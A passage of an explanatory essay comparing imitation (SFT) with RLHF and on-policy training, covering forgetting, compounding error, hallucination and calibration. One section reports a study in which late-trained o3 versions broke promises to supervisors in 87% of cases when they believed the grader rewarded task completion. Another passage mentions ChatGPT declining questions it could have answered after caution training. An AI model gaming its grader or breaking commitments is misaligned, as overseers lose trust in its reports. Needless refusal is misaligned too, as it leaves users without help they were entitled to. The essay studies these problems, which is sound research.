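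Labellers ranked InstructGPT, the RLHF model, first, followed by the SFT model, prompted GPT-3 and plain GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points), to prompted GPT-3's in 71% and to plain GPT-3's in 85%. These percentages are best taken as rough, because InstructGPT's lead over prompted GPT-3 was no bigger than its lead over the higher-ranked SFT model. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it.

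The study also supports using small demonstration sets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples from each. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations. As with LIMA, a smaller set of more suitable examples produced the better model, though RLHF then improved on it.

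But RLHF also used more data, adding the labellers' rankings and 31,000 prompts for the model to train on. We can't tell from the comparison how good the SFT model would have been if the labellers had written more demonstrations instead of ranking answers. Ouyang and colleagues even used the reward model, which was trained on those rankings, to choose the best version of the SFT model, so the SFT result also depended partly on the rankings.

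RLHF also changed several things at once, and advocates of feedback have three separate arguments for why it should do better than demonstrations alone.

### Learning what is wrong

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that demonstrations supply only positive examples. A teacher who chooses every example can, through malice or neglect, leave out the cases that would show the learner its rule is wrong. If the learner can try out answers and ask whether they are right, a teacher who replies truthfully can no longer hide the mistake.

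LIMA's recommendation of a sedative for a neighbour's dog is plausibly an error that its demonstrations failed to rule out. The thirteen refusals in its training data could have taught it to refuse requests that would hurt someone, or only requests that sound malicious. These rules lead to different responses to a polite question about a barking dog, and the thirteen examples may have included nothing like it. If LIMA had been trained with feedback, it would have answered the question during training and a labeller would have marked the answer down.

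Feedback can correct only the mistakes a model makes while someone is scoring its answers, so the developers still have to choose the prompts well. The training algorithm also has to infer which part of an answer was at fault from a single score for the whole answer. Goldberg calls this the credit assignment problem and counts it among the main reasons reinforcement learning is harder than SFT.

Goldberg's main argument is that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg is unconvinced by the popular argument that SFT penalises good answers merely for differing from the demonstration, because SFT works well in practice despite this.

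### Judging is easier than writing

Many people who can't write a good poem can tell which of two poems is better. If the same is true of answers to users' questions, training on rankings could teach a model to write better answers than the people who wrote its demonstrations.

SFT alone can't make a model favour good answers over bad ones, because a perfect imitator produces both in the same proportions as its demonstrators. A judge can select the good ones from the model's own answers. Suppose a model writes exactly as well as its demonstrators, and a judge always picks the better of two of its answers. On average, the chosen answer is better than 67% of the demonstrators' answers. If the judge picks the best of nine, the average rises to 90%.

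Real judges are less reliable, and even small errors remove much of the gain. If a judge picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other, the average winner beats only 58% of the demonstrators' answers. Repeating this selection during training can improve the answers further, but only in qualities that the judge detects.

The argument favours using judgements of answers, but developers can do this without reinforcement learning. LIMA's Stack Exchange answers, for example, were chosen by readers' votes and were better than a typical forum post. A developer can also have a model write several answers and fine-tune on the best one as a demonstration.

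### Errors that compound

The third argument comes from research on robots and games, where the usual name for imitation is behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider an imitator that acts for $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that it departs from the expert at a step, measured in situations that the expert gets into. If each step can cost at most 1, the imitator's expected total cost satisfies

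$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

On some tasks, an imitator's extra error does grow with the square of the task's length. An imitator that has only watched a good driver has seen only the middle of the road. Once it drifts onto the verge, no demonstration covers its situation, and it is likely to make further mistakes.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the imitator is completely lost from then on, it fails at the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of failures is

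$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

when $\varepsilon T$ is small. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an imitator that never recovers fails at about 5 steps out of 100 and about 19 out of 200. If it recovered at once from every error, it would fail at only 0.1 and 0.2 steps on average.

SFT has the same weakness in principle. In training, the model only continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

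Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger as a remedy. The imitator first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert records the right action for each situation the imitator reached. Those records join the dataset, the imitator trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss is then about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length $T$.

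How far this applies to language models is in dispute. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss used in SFT. They assume that one set of parameters governs every step, that some setting of those parameters matches the expert exactly, and that the total reward for a task is at most $R$ however long the task is. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is then of the order of

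$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the imitator could have become. The length of the task has dropped out. The older analysis counted errors step by step, while the logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so a low loss means that the imitator is likely to get the entire sequence right.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can prevent error from growing with the square of the task's length, even if it can question the expert as it learns. One such assumption is that parameters are shared, which is true of language models. But people don't always write the same answer to the same question, and Foster and colleagues find that when experts vary, the squared growth can return if the total reward rises with length, unless mistakes are recoverable. In their small experiments on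 text generation, the length of the task made little difference.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also question what it would mean for a language model to recover from a mistake. A driver can steer back onto the road, but a model can't delete a token it has already written. Reasoning models can partly recover by writing that a step was wrong and starting again. Models fine-tuned on the s1 and LIMO demonstrations learned this habit, but from other models' mistakes rather than their own.

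Missing examples explain LIMA's trouble with longer conversations more simply than a basic flaw in imitation, such as compounding error. Training on 30 example dialogues nearly fixed the problem, even though LIMA never trained on its own replies.

### Preference data or on-policy training

RLHF's advantage over SFT could come from the preference data or from training on the model's own text. Swamy and colleagues separated the two by comparing methods that learn from the same preferences. One was DPO on a fixed set of ranked pairs, and the other trained the model on its own answers, ranked by a reward model.

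In theory, the on-policy method should have no advantage. A reward model learns only from the original rankings, so its scores for fresh answers add no new human judgement. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the assistant can represent the same scoring rules, and training finds the exact optimum, both methods produce the same model.

The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a family of small open models called Pythia. Both methods and the reward model started from the same SFT model, and the reward model learned from the same preferences. For the on-policy method, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The two methods used the same loss and training settings and differed only in their pairs.

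With GPT-4o as judge, the on-policy method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of on-policy training also improved a model that had already been trained with ordinary DPO on the same preferences.

The researchers' explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from a limited number of rankings than the model that writes the summaries can learn directly. Two of their measurements support this. Reward models that score a whole summary predicted unseen preferences better than the token-by-token scores implicit in DPO. A reward model much smaller than the writing model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the writing model's size, which suggests that judging was easier.

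They then predicted two cases in which on-policy training should lose its advantage. The first was two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, and on-policy training gained only about one point on them. The second was replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in order, and there on-policy training gained nothing. A judge would have to know the reference to apply that score, and a writer who knew the reference could copy it.

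Training on its own text therefore seems to help a model because it makes use of a good judge, which supports the argument that judging is easier than writing. Adding many original prompts to the on-policy training nearly tripled its data but barely changed the win rate. However, these results come from small models on one main task, and every model in the comparison had access to preference data. They don't show how well a better set of demonstrations would have done.

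On-policy training may also preserve what a model could already do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, with either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

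To find out why, they trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Small |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | Large |
| SFT | Outside sources | No | Large |

GRPO scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. 1–0 Reinforce discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the right ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO, used correct demonstrations paired with another model's errors. The difference came from the source of the answers, not from negative examples. These results contradict Lai and colleagues, who credited negative examples for the same effect in 2025. Goldberg's point may still hold for other benefits of feedback, but it doesn't explain this one.

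In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20% and "7" 20%. If it trains on its own correct guesses, it moves to 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with perfect accuracy is closer to the original in KL divergence. Training on demonstrations that label every even digit "2" would also produce perfect accuracy, but would move the network much further from its original distribution.

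The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and reinforcement learning in the digit experiment, and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which labels for the digit task would give perfect accuracy while changing the model as little as possible, and used them as demonstrations. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitation therefore causes little forgetting if the demonstrations are close to what the model would have written. This is difficult in practice because people who write demonstrations don't know what the model would have written, a problem that training on the model's own samples avoids.

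Reinforcement learning can also weaken abilities a model already had. InstructGPT did worse than plain GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix pretraining text back into RLHF to limit the decline. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only correctness, on tasks where the model could already produce some right answers. Rewarding a model for pleasing people may move it further from its original behavior.

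### Using demonstrations on-policy

If much of the benefit comes from training on the model's own text, developers might get it without collecting preferences. Several methods try this using only demonstrations.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from a model that has already been through SFT. The model answers the prompts in the demonstration set, and training then applies a DPO-style loss to pairs in which the demonstration is preferred and the model's own answer is rejected. The improved model writes new answers for the next round. In one example, a user asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The model's original answer gave made-up exact percentages, while the demonstration included a disclaimer about lacking current data and named buses as the traditional choice.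 After one round, the model no longer gave percentages.

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues, and ran SPIN on 50,000 of the same prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, while two more passes of ordinary SFT added less than one point. A DPO model trained from the same starting point on 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4 did about as well as SPIN after one round and worse than SPIN after two. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence about which answers people would prefer. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI models had generated the dialogues.

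It isn't obvious why SPIN should beat SFT at all. Swamy and colleagues show that a simplified version, with a linear loss in place of DPO's logistic one, is SFT in disguise. If the rejected answers always come from the current model, the average effect of pushing them down is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers must still add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

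Penalizing all of a model's answers equally teaches it nothing. But the logistic loss used in practice gives more weight to pairs that the model can't yet tell apart, and SPIN's gains presumably depend on this weighting.

Unlike SFT, SPIN requires the model to generate a new answer to every prompt in each round, and its loss requires a frozen copy of the previous round's model. SPIN also assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's answer, so it treats the model's answer as worse even when the two are equally good. Training settles only when the model's answers match the demonstrations, so, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the demonstrations limit how well the model can perform.

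*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) turns demonstrations into a reward. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. A separate embedding model converts each answer and the demonstration into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward for an answer is the cosine similarity between its list and the demonstration's, so an answer can score well even if its wording differs from the demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase this reward, as in RLHF.

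A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 demonstrations from the Infinity dataset, won 21.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR, and 30.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) and HumanEval (programming) after training on another dataset, Tulu.

| Training | Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B, HumanEval | Qwen-7B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen-7B, HumanEval |
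|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.0 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 56.7 |
| SFT | 23.1 | 44.5 | 41.6 | 65.2 |
| RLSR | 32.7 | 40.2 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| SFT, then RLSR | 24.3 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 66.5 |

RLSR preserved the base models' exam scores and SFT lowered them, as expected from the forgetting results. But the models learned more programming from SFT. Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher for SFT than for RLSR, so SFT may have changed the models more for that reason alone.

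RLSR needs an embedding model and eight generated answers per prompt, so it takes considerably more compute than SFT. The quality of its reward also depends on the embedding. An answer that copies the demonstration's content but gets one name or date wrong can have an embedding very similar to the demonstration's, and it then scores almost as well as a correct answer.

On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate text from a stronger teacher model. In the on-policy form, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced under the subtitle "Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes", the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. One common loss, for an answer $y$ that the student has written, is

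$$\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

If the student writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the teacher's probabilities will differ sharply from the student's at the word "Sydney" and hardly at all before it, so training corrects the error where it occurred. This largely avoids the credit assignment problem. It also resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert who corrects the learner in situations the learner's own actions led to. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) draws this connection explicitly.

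The method needs a stronger teacher whose token probabilities are accessible, which rules out many commercial models. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) removes that requirement by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a demonstration and an instruction to answer "with a response of your own", while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities on that answer towards the teacher's.

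URIAL achieved its improvement with worked examples in the prompt, and self-distillation can be seen as a way to make that kind of improvement permanent, so the prompt no longer needs the examples. Sampling from the student also matters, since *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* found that training on text from the teacher did substantially worse than training on the student's own attempts.

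Self-teaching is limited by how much the model can learn from reading a demonstration, and a weak model that makes no use of the example in its prompt would have nothing to teach itself. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can produce one, especially when given a worked solution, but that building and testing a useful self-teacher still takes resources.

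### Rewards that models exploit

All of this assumes that a higher score means a better answer. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, only approximates what people want. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including tricks the designers didn't foresee. This is the main objection to replacing demonstrations with feedback, and it gets stronger as models become able to reason about how their work will be graded.

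*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

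Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership valued finishing the task. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

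| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted, even though it believed in each case that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The early version's honesty depended on the grader much less. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so the documents about completion did not create the behaviour.

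The same pattern appeared in 14 evaluations of harmless coding-style choices. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the style they believed the grader preferred. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

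The o3 run rewarded success at tasks, so these results are not direct evidence about RLHF, where the reward comes from human preferences. The trend was also stronger on some evaluations than on others. But the reason given for expecting reward-seeking applies to any training with a grader. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, and if the grader is usually right, further training does not discourage it.

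Demonstrations offer less to exploit. Under SFT, SPIN or on-policy distillation, the model does best by matching its target. RLSR is easier to exploit because it maximises a score, and Wang and colleagues added a penalty for long repeated passages as a precaution. Matching is safer because the model gains nothing by going beyond its demonstrations, but for the same reason it has no incentive to improve on them.

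## The case that imitation teaches a model to guess

A model trained to match its demonstrations copies how sure its demonstrators sound. People who write demonstrations usually sound sure because they know the answer or have just looked it up, but the model can copy their tone without having their knowledge. Critics of imitation argue that SFT therefore teaches a model to guess and to present its guesses as facts.

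### A demonstrator who knows more than the model

Leo Gao made this argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Suppose a human expert has more common sense than the model. The expert rarely needs to ask common-sense questions, so the demonstrations contain few of them, and a model that imitates the expert faithfully will ask just as few. But where the expert relied on knowledge the model lacks, the model has to guess.

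Elementary probability shows what it will write. Let $x$ be the demonstrator's text and $h$ a fact that the demonstrator knows and the prompt doesn't mention. A model that predicts the demonstrations as well as anyone can without seeing $h$ gives the text a probability of

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the model's belief about the fact, and $P(x \mid h)$ is the chance that a demonstrator who knew $h$ would write $x$. Suppose we instead draw a value of $h$ at random from the model's beliefs, then write what a demonstrator who knew that value would write. This procedure produces each text with exactly the same probability. An ideal imitator therefore behaves as if it had guessed the fact at random from its beliefs and then treated the guess as known.

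For example, suppose a user asks who won an obscure prize, and the model has three candidates, A, B and C, with well-calibrated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The demonstrators always know the winner and always answer flatly. The imitator then answers "A" half the time, "B" 30% of the time and "C" 20% of the time, each time as flatly as they did. It never writes "probably A" or "I don't know", because no demonstrator did. Its draw has no connection with who really won, so its chance of being right is

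$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

If it always gave its most probable answer, it would be right 50% of the time, but it would sound no less certain.

In this example, the imitator gives A a probability of 50%, and A is right half the time, so its token confidence and sampled confidence are both calibrated. Only its wording is overconfident. "Miscalibrated" in Gao's title therefore describes what an imitator states and does. If a model's token probabilities get worse after SFT, the cause must be something else, such as many passes over a small dataset.

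Gao worries most that the model will guess at information missing from the prompt without any sign in its output that it is guessing. Developers could in theory avoid this by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people rely on far too much unstated knowledge for that to be practical.

A demonstrator who has less knowledge than the model causes the opposite error. The model requests information it doesn't need, then ignores it to reproduce the human's poor decision. Gao thinks this is usually less dangerous, though it can make a model look less capable than it is. The same model can make both errors in different subjects.

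The argument applies to missing skills as well as missing facts. Suppose the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator. A model that imitates the demonstrator but is bad at arithmetic will use the calculator just as seldom and get its sums wrong. Gao expects the problem to persist in superhuman models, since imitation never rewards a model for matching its caution to its own abilities.

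### A guess that becomes evidence

Two months earlier, in *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) had used the same sum over hidden facts to study what happens after a model guesses. Their account and the one about demonstrators' knowledge describe two stages of one process, though Huyen (2023), in an introduction to RLHF, treats them as separate hypotheses about hallucination.

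In the main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which don't mention the tip. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, but half the time it finds the frog.

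The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's choice is evidence of nothing, but the model treats the two alike. Causal inference has a notation for the difference, in which $\text{do}(a)$ means that the choice $a$ was made without the hidden information:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

To avoid the delusion, an agent must learn from the results of its actions and not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues tested both ways of learning on a simulated slot machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In the three runs they show for each, the agent that treated its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them and settled on a wrong arm twice, while the agent that learned only from payouts found the best arm all three times.

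The successful agent was guessing too. It picked an arm by sampling from its beliefs about which was best, then acted like an expert who knew that arm was best, as in Gao's description. Guessing works on a slot machine because the agent can learn from the payout that a guess was bad and try again. A user who asks a factual question usually gets one answer and has no payout to check it against.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that isn't sure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text the model is continuing now names Maxwell as the author. People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may treat its guess as fact and base further statements on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation contains enough information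 to determine the hidden facts, and large when it doesn't.

This differs from the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to fix, which shrink as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion remains no matter how capable the model is or how much data it has, because the records omit what the expert knew.

Douglas and colleagues showed in a toy game that a model can unlearn the delusion from its own attempts. A player had to open a lock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five were random. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code. A small model trained on their games could learn the first ten settings but not the last five, yet it predicted success as if it had all 15. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, which needed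 only a record of whether each attempt failed, not a reward. The KL divergence between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

### Nobody knows what the model knows

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed training on demonstrations among the reasons why false answers were hard to fix (OpenAI, 2022). The best response to a question depends on what the model knows, but a demonstration reflects what its writer knows.

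John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expanded on this in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. As The Decoder, a technology news site, reports it, Schulman compared a base model to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from the graph. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction, and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to report what it knows. If a demonstration gives the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo as "Solo", and the graph doesn't contain it, the model learns to produce an answer it doesn't have. The demonstration is true in both cases. What it teaches depends on the model:

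| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator answers | To report what it knows | To assert what it doesn't know |
| Demonstrator says "I don't know" | To withhold what it knows | To admit ignorance |

The people who write demonstrations can check whether an answer is accurate, but they can't tell whether the model already knows the facts in it. Better fact-checking doesn't solve this, because an accurate demonstration can still train the model to state facts it doesn't know.

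Goldberg restated Schulman's argument in more detail and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory. This excludes summaries, where the prompt contains the facts, and stories, which do not have to be factual. The harm from a thousand demonstrations could therefore depend on their mix of tasks. LIMA's 150 stories and poems give the model little practice at asserting facts it does not know, but the 400 Stack Exchange answers could give it a lot.

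Goldberg sees two possible outcomes when a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know. The model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use, since the training is meant to improve answers to other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it knows the facts, so the training does more harm the more the model generalises from it.

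The same reasoning applies when the demonstrator is another model. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, using Alpaca's recipe, would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that they would pick up the larger model's refusals, and so decline some questions they could have answered. This matters for the case for small datasets because the model that did so well against Meta's RLHF model was trained on a thousand long Alpaca answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten. Its win rates measure which answers a judge liked, so they can't show whether it also learned to guess.

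Schulman thought demonstrations could help with honesty by teaching a model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. But in his view they can't teach it when to do so, because that depends on the model's own knowledge, and reinforcement learning should teach this instead.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects to score $p - c(1-p)$ by giving it. This is better than the 0 points for abstaining only if

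$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If it loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. With no penalty, the model should always guess. Goldberg suggests a reward like this, and Santosh Vempala, who wrote *Why language models hallucinate* with researchers at OpenAI, also proposes scoring uncertainty as zero and errors as negative.

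In the prize example, the model's best candidate, "A", has a probability of 50%. At $c = 1$, answering "A" and abstaining earn the same score on average. At $c = 3$, answering "A" loses a point on average, so the model should abstain. The ideal imitator answers anyway and loses more, 1.48 points on average, because it sometimes picks B or C. To apply this reward, the grader only has to check the answers and doesn't need to know what the model has learned. The penalties teach the model which guesses to withhold.

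This reward requires only that a model's confidence fall on the correct side of the threshold, so Gao's conclusion that reward is highest when a model is calibrated is slightly too strong. At $c = 3$, a model gets the maximum score by answering every question where its chance of being right is above 75% and declining the rest, even if its answers don't distinguish 80% confidence from 99%.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't let developers set $c$ either. Its reward model learns from rankings, which Schulman said give little indication of how much better one answer is than another. Suppose labellers prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time, and a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a wrong answer scores 0, "I don't know" scores about 1 and a right answer about 4. The model should then answer whenever $4p > 1$, where $p$ is its probability of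 being right, so it should answer when it is more than 25% sure. That threshold depends on how consistently the labellers ranked the answers, not on how much damage a false answer does.

### What logic settles and what it doesn't

Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", and part of it does. If demonstrators know facts the model lacks and always answer without hedging, a model that imitates them perfectly must assert more than its knowledge supports. The threshold also follows from algebra. But a real model fine-tuned on a thousand examples does not imitate perfectly, and experiments are needed to find out what it learns from them.

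Several readers who commented on Goldberg's essay raised this kind of objection. Schulman's picture assumes that fine-tuning leaves stored facts unchanged, but full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Training on the "Solo" example could store information about the film in those weights, as pretraining does with new facts, and few people claim that pretraining teaches models to lie.

Gao blames pretraining for hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3, since it also trains a model to imitate people who know more than it does. Learning about one film also doesn't teach a model about films that no demonstration mentions. Still, the argument depends on the model generalising from the demonstrations to guessing about other facts. LIMA's developers trained it on the same thousand examples up to 15 times, so it may have memorised the unfamiliar facts instead of learning to guess. Researchers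 can test this by varying how many of the demonstrated facts a model already knows.

The argument also assumes that a model has some internal sign of which answers are guesses, because without one no reward could teach it to withhold them. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Schulman argued that pretraining makes predictions of single tokens well calibrated, so the model must have the information it needs to judge longer answers too, but acknowledged that models have a hard time at the edge of their knowledge, which is where abstention matters most. Huyen calls it a big claim that models know what they know. Good calibration on single tokens doesn't automatically extend to whole answers, since a date like the invented birthday described earlier can consist of fairly probable tokens and still be very unlikely as a whole.

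Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that developers need reinforcement learning. The argument applies only to demonstrations written without checking what the model knows. Developers could question the model first and write "I don't know" for exactly the questions it gets wrong, which would remove both harmful cells in the table.

Reward training needs a grader that recognises made-up answers. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", and labellers often can't check a claim. Huyen points out that InstructGPT hallucinated more after RLHF than after SFT alone, the opposite of what Schulman's argument might suggest. Goldberg proposes having a second model check whether the trained model's answer agrees with the human demonstration. RLSR later did something similar with embeddings.

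The model must also say "I don't know" before anyone can reward it for doing so. If it says so once in a thousand answers and writes eight answers to each prompt, more than 99% of prompts will produce no "I don't know" to reward. Goldberg proposes starting with some demonstrations of "I don't know", then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to say it. Either kind of training can make a model say it too often. OpenAI found that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

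The usual KL penalty makes the change harder still because, as Gao notes, it applies to improvements in calibration as strongly as to any other change. If the model with three candidates starts out abstaining 0.1% of the time and $c = 3$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ still abstains only 0.4% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it abstains 98% of the time, but the weaker penalty also leaves the model freer to exploit the grader's mistakes.

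With a milder penalty for errors of $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 33%, so the same model should answer, and "A" is the only candidate with a positive expected score. The imitator gave "A" a probability of 50%, which matched how often "A" is right. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises that probability to about 97%, although "A" is still right only half the time.

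## The case that reward training, not imitation, damages calibration

Some researchers who study a model's probabilities argue that the loss used in pretraining and SFT brings those probabilities closer to the model's accuracy, while training on rewards moves them further from it. Critics of imitation, who reach nearly the opposite conclusion, look mainly at the model's words, which sound sure because its demonstrators sounded sure.

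### Why cross-entropy favours accurate probabilities

Statisticians call a loss proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose a model meets many questions that each have two possible answers, and the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of $q$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

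The average loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.673. It rises to 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 1.848 at $q = 0.99$. Extreme confidence raises it so much because the loss on a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches one. More generally, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that the average cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, plus a constant. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match.

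Suppose the model instead earned one point for each right answer. Its average score would be $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that it gives the likelier answer. This score rises linearly with $q$, so the model would do best by giving the likelier answer every time ($q = 1$). Its probability would then no longer indicate how often that answer is right.

Training with a proper loss doesn't by itself show that a real model is calibrated. The loss guarantees calibration only at its exact minimum, which no model reaches. The guarantee also applies to strings of tokens, whereas a user cares about what an answer means.

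### A correction that would lower the loss

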